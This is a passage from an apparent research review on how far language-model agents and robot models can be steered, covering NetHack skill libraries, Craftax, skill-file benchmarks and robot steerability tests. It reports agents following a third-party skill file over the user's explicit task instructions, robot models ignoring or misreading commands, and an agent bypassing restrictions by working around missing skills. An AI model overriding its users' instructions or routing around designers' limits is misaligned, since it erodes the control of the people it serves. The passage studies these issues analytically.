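| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | not reported | 0% |

The differences are far too large to be noise. The standard error for MaestroMotif on the Delphi task, for example, was 1.2 percentage points. The specialised agents also trained for days on each task, while MaestroMotif had no further training after learning its skills.

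MaestroMotif's advantage came from having trained skills and a program to call them, not from the information in its prompts. The researchers tested this by giving the Llama agent and Motif everything that MaestroMotif's prompts contained, including the skill descriptions and the generated code. The Llama agent's success in reaching the Mines went from 0.1% to 0.3%, and Motif's stayed at 9%. Cupiał and colleagues later saw a similar effect with programmed skills, which raised the share of games in which 14 language models reached the second level from 13% to 72% on average.

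The table compares agents that had the skills with agents that didn't, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from the skills or from the code. Testing a Llama model that picked one of the same five skills at each decision, without writing a program, would have shown which.

### Why a high score proved so little

Some of the score maximisers that Klissarov and colleagues tested had learned by copying an expert. These agents earned many points but seldom did any of the tasks in these tests, even though they had more actions to choose from than MaestroMotif.

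Their poor results are a fair criticism of using the score as a goal. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that an agent can raise its score without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. They instead reward agents for revealing new parts of the map. Because the map is finite, an agent must go further into the dungeon to keep earning this reward.

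The result is much weaker evidence about obedience, because nobody had asked the score maximisers to visit the Delphi or to trade. It also depends on which agents MaestroMotif is compared with. When Matthews and colleagues trained an ordinary agent to reveal the map, it entered the Gnomish Mines in somewhat under half of its games. An agent also rewarded for going back up entered them far more often. Neither agent had any instructions in words. Both trained for 40 billion steps, ten times as many as in MaestroMotif's published settings, and had the game's full set of actions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with the 46% in the table. Still, they suggest that MaestroMotif leads earlier agents partly because those agents were trained on a badly chosen goal.

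### The engineering behind the descriptions

When Klissarov and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system, the results showed that its success also depended on much besides the descriptions.

Larger Llama models wrote programs that produced clearly better agents. Revising the code after a simulated test helped the 405-billion-parameter model but made no significant difference to smaller ones, which presumably couldn't make good use of the results. These findings suggest the approach could improve with better models, because a designer can keep the same trained skills and let a newer model write the code. But better code can't make the hero better at fighting, so at some point the skills will limit the agent.

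The skills had to be trained together. When the researchers trained each skill in separate games, most of the five earned little of their own reward. A Merchant that starts every game at the top of the dungeon, for example, rarely meets a shopkeeper. In joint training, the skills for exploring and using stairs improved first and took the hero to places where the Merchant and the Worshipper could practise. Matthews and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about their own two-level agent. They attribute its advantage to better exploration rather than long-term planning, because how far ahead the upper level looked hardly affected the results.

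The design of the neural network mattered as much. Results collapsed when the researchers gave each skill its own output layer instead of marking the active skill in the input. They suspect that the skills interfered with one another during learning because some ran far more often than others. The Discoverer, for example, ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper. Performance also dropped to about 30% of its full level when the researchers withheld the hero's statistics from the judging model, although the descriptions stayed the same.

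These findings qualify the idea that people without technical expertise can design an agent by describing skills. Someone who knew NetHack well but nothing about neural networks could have written all five descriptions and still ended up with an agent that barely worked, with no way of knowing that the descriptions were fine. The idea becomes more plausible once experts have solved these problems for one game, because other designers can then reuse the solution. It is unclear how much of the solution carries over to other environments, since Klissarov and colleagues tested only NetHack. They note in their overview that all methods of this kind assume the language model already knows something about the environment, and people have written a great deal about NetHack.

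### Ability and obedience in the same number

The experiments show that people's descriptions, with a lot of engineering, can produce an agent that does several quite different things on request. Before MaestroMotif, no agent that learned to act through NetHack's primitive actions had come close to fulfilling requests this complex. But the results only roughly indicate how much control the descriptions provide.

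The researchers who described the skills had also built the system, and they knew which statistics the judging model would receive and what kind of wording had worked in Motif. Some of their phrases, such as the instruction that the Worshipper should identify items "rather than" pray, look like corrections to earlier attempts, though they don't say how many they made. They brought in no outside designers or users, and they didn't record how long the descriptions, prompts and checks took, so the experiment didn't measure how much labour the method saves.

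The tasks also fit the skills closely. Three of the skills cover the exploration and use of stairs needed to reach the Mines, Minetown and the Delphi. The Merchant skill covers two of the three interaction tasks, and the Worshipper skill covers the third. The researchers had good reasons for their choice of tasks, which they took from the game's original research paper and an illustrated guide for players. But they also chose the skills, so the success rates only cover requests they had anticipated. Users with other requests would probably get worse results.

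It is also hard to tell from success rates on the navigation tasks how well the agent follows requests, because some heroes will enter the Mines whatever the user wants. A hero who keeps going down will come to a level between 2 and 4 with two staircases, one of which leads to the Mines. To interpret the 46%, we would need to know how often the same agent enters the Mines when the user asks it to stay out. The request would explain very little of the 46% if that rate were 40%, but nearly all of it if the rate were 2%.

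The composite tasks are better evidence, because a hero is unlikely to fulfil them by accident. Golden Exit ends with an attempt to quit, which an agent pursuing score or survival would have no reason to make. It is therefore close to the kind of request that the authority argument depends on, one that makes the agent do worse by the usual measure. MaestroMotif's agents completed it in about a quarter of their games. Level Up & Sell forbids the hero to leave the first level too early. The researchers scored each composite task only as a whole, so the 93% failure rate on Level Up & Sell doesn't show how often the hero broke this rule. A hero that failed may have gone downstairs too soon, or it may have stayed on the first level as instructed and died there.

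The same uncertainty affects the Delphi result, where the success rate was 29%. Some of the 71-point shortfall is a producibility gap, because a hero with these skills often dies on the way down even if the program is perfect. Some may be a steerability gap, if the model wrote a program that used the skills badly. We can't tell from the experiment how much each gap contributes. This matters because more training would help with the first, while clearer requests or a better coding model would help with the second.

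### What five skills can't express

Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the set of skills limits what the agent can do, and Matthews and colleagues restate a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric that makes the cost precise. Regret is the total reward that an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. For an agent that takes T primitive actions by making m choices among a fixed set of skills,

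regret over T actions = regret over m choices of skill + T·(V* − V*_skills)

where V* is the best average reward per action that any policy can earn, and V*_skills is the best that any combination of the skills can earn. Suppose V* is 0.010, V*_skills is 0.007 and the game lasts 10,000 actions. The second term is then 10,000 × 0.003 = 30. The agent loses those 30 units even if it always picks the right skill. The first term, meanwhile, usually shrinks faster than it would without skills, because the agent has far fewer decisions to learn.

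A designer can reduce the second term by adding skills, but this may also make results worse. Matthews and colleagues compared two ways of using additional reward functions. In an earlier method, each reward defines one skill and the agent picks among them. Its results got worse as the number of skills grew from two to five. In their own method, the upper level sets a weight for each reward and a single policy pursues the weighted mixture. Three possible weights for each of five rewards give 243 combinations, some of them equivalent. Results with this method generally improved as they added rewards. A mixture can also produce behaviour that none of the rewards produces alone.

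Mixing skills could improve control as well as performance. A user who wanted a cautious explorer could turn down the weight on fighting without asking the designer for a new skill. Matthews and colleagues didn't try this, since their upper level learns its weights from a single reward and users can't give it instructions. In MaestroMotif, a program can only switch skills on and off. If a user asks the hero to explore without fighting, the program can either run the Discoverer skill, which includes fighting, or leave it out.

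### An experiment that would isolate control

The cheapest improvement would be to use the existing skills with pairs of opposite requests, and to count the same behaviour under both.

| Request | Opposite request | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Delphi after visiting the Mines | Reach the Delphi without visiting the Mines | Games in which the hero enters the Mines |
| Sell something before leaving level 4 | Never sell anything | Sales |
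| Explore three levels and kill every monster you meet | Explore three levels and kill nothing | Kills per level explored |

The difference between the two counts measures how much the request changes the behaviour. An agent that gets better at everything won't automatically score higher, because it has to do more of something when asked and less of it when told not to. The last pair should fail with the present skills, and how it fails would be informative. The model might warn the user that no combination of skills can comply, or it might write a program that kills things anyway, without warning the user. The experimenters should also report how many heroes lived long enough to make the choice, because a hero that died early could be mistaken for one that held back.

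A second test would estimate how much of the 71-point shortfall comes from the skills and how much from the way the model combines them. Programmers who know NetHack and the five skills would write the best policies over skills they could for the same requests. If their programs reached the Delphi in 35% of games, compared with 29% for the model's programs, at least 6 points of the shortfall would be a steerability gap, because the skills allowed a better result than the user got. The other 65 points would mostly reflect the skills, unless the programmers had also missed better combinations.

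Neither test would examine the designer's control, which depends on whether changing a description changes the skill. Klissarov and colleagues trained one set of descriptions three times and never varied the wording. The natural next step is to ask people from outside the project to describe different versions of a skill, for instance a Discoverer that avoids fights and one that seeks them out. Once both are trained, the same people would judge the results without knowing which is which. The experimenters should also vary the phrasing and record the hours spent. Each variant needs its own training run of billions of steps, which probably explains why nobody has done this with NetHack. A smaller game would make the experiment practical, but it would lack some of the difficulty that makes the original result impressive.

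## Comparisons of who supplies the skills and at what level the model acts

MaestroMotif combined people's descriptions, trained skills and generated code, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Other experiments vary one choice at a time. Some keep the game the same and change whether the model picks key presses or whole skills. Others change whether a person or a model writes the skills or the instruction files that many agents now read before they act.

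### Key presses, skills or both

Cupiał and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these comparisons with CodeHack, their library of hand-written NetHack skills. A language model using CodeHack can choose from the game's own commands (primitive actions), the library's 78 programs (skills), or both (mixed control). The same software tracks the map and the inventory in all three cases, and the prompts differ only in the actions they list, so any consistent difference in results should come from the level at which the model acts.

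They tested 14 models without further training, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played 64 games per condition (32 for GPT-5), with a limit of 5,000 steps per game. They measured progress with the method from BALROG. For both the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the hero reached, they looked up how often human players who got that far went on to win, then kept the higher percentage.

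| Average over 14 models | Primitive actions | Mixed | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%, mainly because the model made only about a fifth as many decisions. GPT-5 dominates the average cost, at $50.41 per game with primitive actions and $6.44 with skills, but the combined cost of the other 13 models still fell by more than 80%. GPT-5 also got much deeper into the game with skills, reaching the fourth level in 84% of its games, compared with 3% without them.

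The same pattern appeared in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small test levels out of NetHack's rules. GPT-5's success rate averaged 55 percentage points higher with skills across seven tasks. In one task, the hero must find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur that blocks the way to the stairs. GPT-5 succeeded in 28% of attempts with primitive actions and 97% with skills.

Among these models, the benefit of skills mostly grew with size, whereas the weakness argument implies that human design will matter less as models improve. Llama models with 3 billion parameters got 1.7 times as deep with skills as without, and those with 70 billion got 3 times as deep. A weak model apparently can't make much use of good skills. The trend may reverse for models strong enough to write the skills themselves, as GPT-6 Astra did when it won the game, but none of the 14 models was given the chance to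 do so.

Models given both skills and primitive actions (mixed control) made 95% as much progress on average as they did with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost. Results differed greatly between models. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, fell from 0.89% progress with skills alone to 0.13% with mixed control, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B did about equally well either way. Under mixed control, a model has to decide how closely to control the hero as well as what to do next, and some models do this badly.

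### Training with and without skills

Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B, by reinforcement learning, with the change in game score as the reward. On average, training raised the deepest level the hero reached by about 0.4 with primitive actions, by 2.7 with skills and by 3.2 with mixed control. The gains with skills and mixed control were 7.2 and 8.6 times the gain with primitive actions. Even after training, agents with primitive actions reached only level 1.5 on average, while agents with skills had reached level 2.5 before any training.

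The comparison isn't quite even, because agents with skills played more of the game per training update. All the agents received the same number of updates, but one decision to run a skill can cover dozens of key presses. This is a real advantage of skills, but it means the result doesn't show how fast each kind of agent learns from the same amount of play.

Results improved again when the small models were first trained to copy 1,024 games played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. After this step and reinforcement learning, Qwen 3.5 4B reached 5.25% progress, compared with 4.64% for GPT-5, which used the same skills but had no training on the task. With good skills and some training, a small model can therefore match a much larger one that hasn't been trained on the task.

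Training also changed how agents used mixed control. In Llama's median game, the share of decisions that called a skill rose from 41% to 78%. A model can evidently learn to choose well among ready-made skills. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found the same in a very different setting with *MAESTRO*, a system unrelated to MaestroMotif. They left a collection of expert models and skills unchanged and trained only the small model that decides which to call. Average accuracy on ten sets of questions about images rose from 52.7% to 70.1%.

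### When the library lacks a skill

No practical skill library can cover everything that happens in NetHack. To test the effect of gaps, Cupiał and colleagues divided the 78 skills into five families and removed one family at a time while Gemma 4 31B played. Removing the exploration and navigation family reduced performance most, because it includes the skills for using stairs. Performance generally fell less under mixed control, because the model could attempt the missing behaviour with primitive actions.

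In one of GPT-5's games, for example, the hero was inside a vault, a closed room full of gold, and a guard demanded that the hero drop the gold and follow him out. CodeHack has no skill for dropping gold. GPT-5 called "explore", which did nothing, opened and cancelled some irrelevant menus, and walked north and back. Eventually it used the game's own commands to drop all 650 gold pieces and follow the corridor, then went back to exploring with skills.

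In another game, the skill for ranged combat returned a message that the hero had nothing to throw. GPT-5 then used primitive actions to throw a javelin, killed the monster and called a skill to collect its weapons. The researchers picked out these two examples and don't know how often such recoveries happen. They also found that GPT-5 sometimes switches to primitive actions too late or uses them aimlessly.

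### When a model proposes the skills

CodeHack's skills came from people who knew NetHack. They wrote the programs, watched people and GPT-5 play with them, and fixed what failed. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, gave most of this work to a language model. Their system trains agents for Craftax, a survival game that borrows from NetHack and runs fast enough for a billion steps of training in about an hour. It works in a loop:

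1. The language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills. For each skill, it writes down what must be true beforehand, what will be true afterwards, and what the skill uses up. Making a stone pickaxe, for instance, requires wood, stone and a nearby table.
2. The system discards skills that the agent could never start, or whose results other skills already achieve. For the rest, the model writes code for a reward and for a test of success.
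3. A planner chains the skills together by matching what one produces with what the next requires, until it comes to one that the agent hasn't learned.
4. Reinforcement learning trains this skill. The agent runs the earlier skills first and continues to improve them, so that each learns to leave the hero in a good position for the next.
5. When some attempts succeed, the model compares them with its own description of the skill. If the description was wrong, the model corrects it and training of that skill starts again.

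The corrections mattered because the model's first guesses were often wrong. It apparently applied the rules of Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron, but in Craftax it takes one. Before corrections, its plan for getting a diamond included gathering 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron, when 9 of wood, 5 of stone and 1 of iron were enough.

In Craftax-Classic, the simpler version of the game, SCALAR's agents collected a diamond in 88.2% of games, compared with 46.9% for the best conventional learner. Without the corrections, the rate dropped to 67.3%. The corrections made a larger difference in a task that requires growing and eating a plant. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the hero has to eat, drink and sleep to survive until then. The manual doesn't mention this. Agents succeeded in about 91% of games with corrections and never without them.

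Corrections also helped when the rules changed after training. When Zabounidis and colleagues doubled the iron needed for a pickaxe, the rate of diamond collection fell to 5.4%. It recovered to 86.1% after the model checked which attempts still worked and revised its description.

SCALAR did worse than every conventional learner at entering the dungeon in the full version of Craftax, with a success rate of 58.4% compared with 77.4% to 96.5%. The conventional learners earned rewards for many kinds of achievements and learned to fight in the process, which helped them survive in the dungeon. SCALAR trained only the skills that the goal seemed to require. It hardly ever made a sword while pursuing a diamond, whereas most of its rivals usually did. A person who dislikes side effects might prefer such an agent, although nobody had asked SCALAR to avoid making swords.

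People still fixed the vocabulary in which the model describes skills, such as what the hero carries and what is nearby, and the system can't handle a skill that needs some other concept. The feedback in step 5 can correct the model's overestimate of how much iron a pickaxe needs. But if a person wanted the diamond collected without killing any animals, the model couldn't learn that from the record of a successful game. Text2Reward's users could point out such a misreading after watching a video, but SCALAR's loop has no step where a person does this.

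### Three different routes to the Gnomish Mines

SCALAR also reached the Gnomish Mines in 9.1% of games, while none of the conventional learners did. NetHack has a different place with the same name, so this figure isn't comparable with results from that game.

| Agent | Game | What reaching the Mines takes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALAR | Craftax | Entering the dungeon and killing eight orcs | 9.1% |
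| MaestroMotif, on request | NetHack | Taking the second staircase on one of levels 2 to 4 | 46% |
| GPT-5 with CodeHack's skills, in ordinary play | NetHack | Taking the second staircase on one of levels 2 to 4 | 47% |

SCALAR's figure also depends on being able to save and restart, which many real settings don't allow. During training, the system saved the game as soon as the hero was ready to practise a new skill and often restarted from there. When Zabounidis and colleagues turned this off, the rate fell from 9.1% to 1.3%.

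The two NetHack figures aren't comparable either, because MaestroMotif's agents had learned their skills from billions of steps of play, while GPT-5 used hand-written programs and had a different limit on game length. But GPT-5 went into the Mines about as often in ordinary play as MaestroMotif did when asked to, which is another reason not to treat the 46% as a measure of how well the agent follows instructions.

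None of these studies compares skills from a person with skills from a model in the same game and with the same training budget. SCALAR shows that a model can propose useful skills if it can correct them, but not whether those skills are better or worse than the ones a person would have described.

### Frontier models without a skill library

The strongest recent models can get far into NetHack without predefined skills. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) used coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. The agents chose primitive actions in batches of up to 30. A batch stopped early if the hero took damage, changed level or met a new monster. The harness recorded every observation, action and result in a log, which the agents could search with code at any time.

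Each agent played five games in a row from the same random seed, so that it could learn from its earlier deaths. Fox and colleagues averaged the best result from each series. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 24.5% progress with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3 reached 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. The log made little difference in the first game of a series, so it helped mainly by recording previous attempts. Some of what the agents remembered may have been useful only in that particular dungeon.

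The best first game reached 25.7%, and the best game in any series reached 40.8%. On BALROG's leaderboard, where the model sees the last 16 observations and has no tools, the best game so far is GPT-6 Astra's, at 20.6%. These scores are maxima, so they aren't comparable with the averages of the 14 models that Cupiał and colleagues tested, but they are far above anything those models achieved with primitive actions.

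A progress figure of 25.7% means that about a quarter of the human players who got as far as the agent went on to win. It doesn't mean that the agent had a one-in-four chance of winning. Those players had usually prepared for what was coming, while an agent that hurries downstairs can get the same figure and die on the next turn.

The agents' instructions included advice from people on when to eat and pray, how to keep monsters away, why not to dig near enemies, and how to recognise the side branches of the dungeon. In CodeHack, people wrote this sort of knowledge into programs, whereas these agents worked out for themselves how to apply it.

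The premise that language models can't act directly still holds for small models that choose one key press at a time. For the strongest models, success now depends heavily on the software around them. Astra's best leaderboard game ended about a fifth of the way up the scale, but the same model won the game with its own harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar contrast on a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning.

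According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), in August 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models could help people program a four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes to complete them all. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes.

The weakness argument therefore now applies mainly to designers who work with small or cheap models.

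### Instruction files for software agents

Outside games, people more often supply knowledge to agents through skill files, which contain instructions. Experiments on these files come closer than any NetHack experiment to directly testing whether people or models should write them.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as cybersecurity, finance and natural science. Files from human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The experts had not written the files for these tasks, and reviewers rejected any file that gave away an answer. But the reviewers also rejected tasks in which the files made no measurable difference, so the average gain is probably larger than an ordinary file would bring to an ordinary task.

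For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the model write its own files before starting the task. Results were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse than with no files, while the experts' files improved results for the same combinations by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the models' files contained errors stated with confidence, others went unread, and writing them took effort away from the task.

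Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, got a much less favourable result for publicly available files. They matched each of 98 files for programmers with a real software project and derived ten requirements from the project that the file should help with. Agents then attempted every requirement with and without the file, using four combinations of model and harness. Across the 3,920 pairs of attempts, agents passed an average of 76.6% of checks without the file and 76.9% with it.

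Four files helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no clear effect. With 98 files and a 5% threshold for significance, chance alone could produce about five such results, so some of the six may be flukes. The most helpful file probably isn't a fluke. It raised the pass ratio by 17.7 points, with gains under all four combinations, because it led agents to use a required software library that they otherwise often left out.

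The worst skill file lowered the pass ratio by 17.0 points because agents followed its ready-made code templates even where the task explicitly told them to do something else, such as putting files in a particular place. In those cases, the file's author had more control over the agent than the user did. Users may well run into this again, because they often install files by authors they don't know. One website listed over 90,000 skill files in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September.

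Newer experiments suggest that the models in SkillsBench wrote bad files because they couldn't find out whether the files worked. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), six models repeatedly revised expert files with no information about results. The pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one revision and by 14.6 after thirty.

Files do help when they come from experience. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), an AI system compiled files from records of attempts that had passed verification. On the EnterpriseOps-Gym benchmark, three models using these files at the lowest reasoning effort did better than the same models did without files at the highest effort. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, for example, passed 37.9% of the tasks with files and 33.3% without. But on another benchmark, extra reasoning helped it more than the files did.

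*Skill∞* (2026) reports that files from an automatic optimiser beat the experts' files on SkillsBench. With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, the pass rates were as follows.

| Source of the files | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Automatic optimisation | 60.7% |
| Human experts | 56.4% |
| No files | 45.5% |
| The model itself, without optimisation | 42.9% |

The experts' files remained better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, but the claim that people write better instructions than models now holds only for models that write them without testing them. People still set the target, as they do with ADIAS.

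### Why a better interface need not mean more control

In all these comparisons, performance improved when someone had packaged the recurring parts of a task to suit the situation. Whether anyone tested the packaged skills seems to matter more than who wrote them. CodeHack's programs and SCALAR's descriptions both went through many rounds of failure and repair. Most of the public files for programmers made no difference, although they also contained what someone considered good practice.

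But none of these experiments asked an agent to behave in an unusual way and checked whether it did. Skills that take a hero from level 1 to level 3 reduce the producibility gap for someone who wants a hero that goes deep, but they may not help someone who wants a hero that doesn't fight. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) points towards a better measure for skill files. Because an agent can pass every test without following its file at all, the study compares what the files recommend with the procedures that agents follow.

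Designers can prevent an action by leaving out the skills for it, which instructions don't let them do. CodeHack has seven separate skills for putting on clothing and armour. If a designer removes them, an agent that can use only skills should be unable to put any on, whatever the model outputs. Under mixed control this restriction disappears, because the agent can use the game's own command for wearing things.

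The vault can be read the same way. Nobody meant to stop the hero from dropping gold, so it was good that GPT-5 found a way to do it. But if the designer had left that skill out on purpose, GPT-5 would have done what the designer wanted to prevent. An agent that can work around missing skills is therefore harder to restrict.

CodeHack would make it fairly easy to test how much this matters, since it already offers all three kinds of control in the same game. An experimenter could count each agent's attacks with and without a request to attack nothing. Agents with mixed control keep 95% of progress, but if they ignored the request more often than agents with skills alone, people would be losing some control that the progress figures don't measure.

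## Benchmarks that test whether models and robots can be steered

Steering benchmarks test whether a finished system complies with specific requests, which the comparisons of skills did not do. Most use short movements or single replies rather than long games. Several also combine compliance and the quality of the result in one score, which makes it harder to see how much control people have.

### Telling a humanoid how to move

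Behaviour foundation models are general-purpose models that turn inputs such as a description or a video into whole-body movement for a humanoid robot. *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them with a benchmark called RoboSteer. The researchers built its tasks mainly from 38,522 human movements in web videos, keeping only those a simulated humanoid could carry out.

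The tasks have three levels. At level 1, the model receives a single condition, such as a text to act out or half of a movement to complete. Level 2 adds a constraint on how the robot should move. Level 3 gives the robot a sequence of text, speech, video and images to follow in turn within one continuous movement.

Scoring starts with the quality of the movement:

BG = 1000 · exp(−0.3·FID − 1.6·MM)

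FID measures how far the statistics of the generated movements are from those of the reference movements. MM measures how far a movement is from its instruction, as judged by a trained neural network. The steering score at level l multiplies quality by the degree to which the robot realised the intention at each level so far:

BSₗ = BG · IR₁ · … · IRₗ

Each IR lies between 0 and 1. For example, MotionCraft, a model that works from text, has a quality score of 119.0 on requests to keep the arms or legs still. Level 1 adds no further requirement here, so IR₁ is 1. The level 2 score is 11.7, so IR₂ must be 11.7/119.0 ≈ 0.10, which means the robot kept the limbs still in about one test in ten. It could not pass by freezing, because the rest of the body had to keep moving.

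A score that multiplies quality by compliance can't distinguish a skilled model from one that reliably complies. A model with a quality score of 120 that complies half the time gets 60, the same as a model with a quality score of 60 that always complies. Gao and colleagues conclude that ability doesn't imply steerability because steering scores are consistently lower than quality scores. But the multiplication would lower the score of any model that sometimes fails to comply. The rankings are better evidence, because TextOp had the lowest quality of the six text-driven models at level 1 but the second-highest steering score at level 2.

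Dividing the published scores gives the share of requests that each model followed.

| Constraint | What counts as success | Share followed, six text-driven models |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Taking less time than the reference movement, or more, as requested | 50% to 56% |
| Path | Moving back and forth, in a circle or in an S | 0% to 37% |
| Order | Doing two actions in the requested order | 12% to 26% |
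| Direction | Ending up roughly to the left or right, as requested | 0% to 25% |
| Repetitions | Doing an action the requested number of times | 4% to 16% |
| Body part | Keeping the arms or legs still while the rest moves | 0.3% to 11% |

The models seem to do best on speed, but a model that ignored the request would pass about half the time if requests for faster and slower movement were equally common. Two models scored exactly 50%. On direction, a robot passes if it ends up at least 10 centimetres away and within 60 degrees of due left or right, whichever was requested, so one that moved that far in a random direction would pass a third of the time. No model reached that rate with any kind of input, perhaps because most of the movements go forwards.

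The level 3 scores don't seem to follow from the formula. An extra factor of at most 1 can't raise a score, yet every model with scores at both levels did better at level 3 than at level 2. MotionCraft, for example, went from 22.7 to 40.7 with text input. Gao and colleagues write that they wanted to keep earlier failures out of level 3, so they may have dropped the level 2 factor. We can't tell from the published scores whether combined requests are harder to follow than single constraints.

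### Opposite commands

A robot can pass a test of a single command by luck, and comparing its results under opposite commands removes this problem. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. It reports the commanded-mode rate, which is the share of attempts in which the robot does what the command specified, and the steer range, which is the difference in outcome between opposite commands.

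Suppose a robot picks up the left cube in 80% of attempts, whichever cube a person asks for. Its steer range is zero, even though its commanded-mode rate for "left" is 80%, which on its own would suggest that the robot follows requests. If it instead picked up the left cube 80% of the time when asked for the left one and 10% of the time when asked for the right one, its steer range would be +0.70.

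Cercola and colleagues wanted to know where in the system a command should go. They added a small generator to π₀, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Before the arm moves, the generator produces a plan latent, a few numbers that represent a decision such as which of two cubes to grasp. It starts from random numbers z and moves them step by step towards a plausible plan. To steer it, the researchers trained a classifier q that estimates which choice y an unfinished plan will lead to, and used it to adjust each step:

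v_guided = v + w · ∇ log q(y | z, t, c)

Here v is the generator's own next step, c is what the robot sees and has been told, t is how far the plan has progressed, and w is the strength of the steering. The last term pushes the plan towards the requested choice. As w increased, the commanded-mode rate rose from 0.48 to 0.94. A similar push on π₀'s motor commands had no reliable effect. The choice of cube is explicit in the plan's three numbers but spread over 128 numbers in the motor commands.

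The researchers then compared giving the command as a plan with giving it in words. All the versions used the same network to move the arm and differed only in how that network received the command.

| Route of the command | Steer range in three training runs | Grasp rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan latent | +0.70, +0.48, +0.45 | 33% |
| A model that reasons in writing, then names a cube | −0.05, +0.03, +0.08 | 50% |
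| The instruction itself, as text given to the arm's network | +0.13, +0.20, +0.20 | 13% |

On average, the plan's steer range was +0.54 and the written reasoner's was +0.02. The written reasoner was almost impossible to steer, even though it led to more successful grasps. This is unusually clear evidence that a more capable system can be harder to steer, since the arm could evidently pick up cubes but didn't pick up the requested one.

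Words may still be useful for controlling robots. The +0.02 comes from one chain of models, in which the request was apparently lost in the reasoner before it reached the arm. Plain text did somewhat better, although its range is hard to interpret with so few grasps. Steering through the plan also has limits, because a person can choose only among alternatives for which someone has trained a classifier, while a sentence can describe anything. A sensible design might have a language model translate the sentence into a choice of plan, much as MaestroMotif's language model translates a request into choices of skill.

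### Robots that follow the scene instead of the sentence

Robot models can learn to ignore instructions when the scenes in their training data are enough to determine the task. For example, every recording of a kitchen with a bowl on the counter might show the robot moving the bowl to the sink. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a robot model without any instructions. That model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. A high success rate on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a robot understood its instructions.

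*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests robot models by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction to a different task that is also possible there. The models often performed the behaviour they had learned for that scene instead. The paper proposes predicting the robot's action with and without the instruction and amplifying the difference.

An instruction can also change a robot's behaviour in a way that doesn't match its meaning. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot model GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when the instruction named a position, such as top or bottom. When the instruction named a colour and the objects had swapped places, it was right only 5% of the time, while a random choice would have been right half the time. During training, "red" had always been paired with a downward movement, so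 the robot moved down even when the red object was at the top. The robot was responding to the instruction, so a test that checked only whether behaviour changed would have counted it as steerable.

Cercola and colleagues offer a way to predict whether a robot will use the information it gets. They calculate how far the scene already gives away the decision:

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

H(y | c) is the remaining uncertainty about the choice y for an observer who sees what the robot sees, and m is the number of options. R is 0 when there are two options and the scene gives no clue to the choice, so that H equals ln 2, and it is 1 when the scene fully determines the choice. In one set of recordings R was 0.47, roughly what it would be if an observer could guess the choice correctly 88% of the time. The researchers replaced some of those recordings with pairs that showed the robot making different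 choices in the same scene. R fell to 0, and the plan's steer range rose from +0.19 to +0.65.

This suggests that designers can make a robot easier to steer by changing what it learns from, even if the steering method stays the same. But in these tests, the added plan input lowered the robot's rate of successful grasps by about 27 percentage points. All the experiments took place in simulation.

### Correcting the agent's picture of the world

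*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a different approach, in which people use language to adjust an agent's world model. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action, and an agent can practise in it before acting for real. If a household robot learns all its tasks in one such simulator, a person can make it more careful at every task by saying once that the floor is slippery. Without the simulator, the person would have to correct the robot on each task separately.

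The researchers tested this in MESSENGER, a game on a 10 × 10 grid. The player must collect a message from one character and deliver it to another while avoiding an enemy. Three sentences describe who plays which role and how each character moves. The hardest test combined characters that had never appeared together in training and gave each a new role or way of moving. When the language-guided model predicted that something would earn or lose points, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 15% for a world model that did not use the text.

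Agents then practised entirely in these simulators, with an expert program correcting their moves. In the hardest test, agents trained in the language-guided simulator earned three to four times as much reward in the real game as those whose simulator ignored the text. The game's manual was used in place of a person's comments, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with people's own descriptions.

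This kind of correction changes what an agent expects to happen but not its goals. It helps if the robot would have dropped the plates because it didn't know about the floor, but a person who wants it to leave the plates alone has to tell it some other way. A standard language network given the same manuals also did much worse than the researchers' design, and in some runs it did no better than a model without text.

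### Prompts compared with changes inside the network

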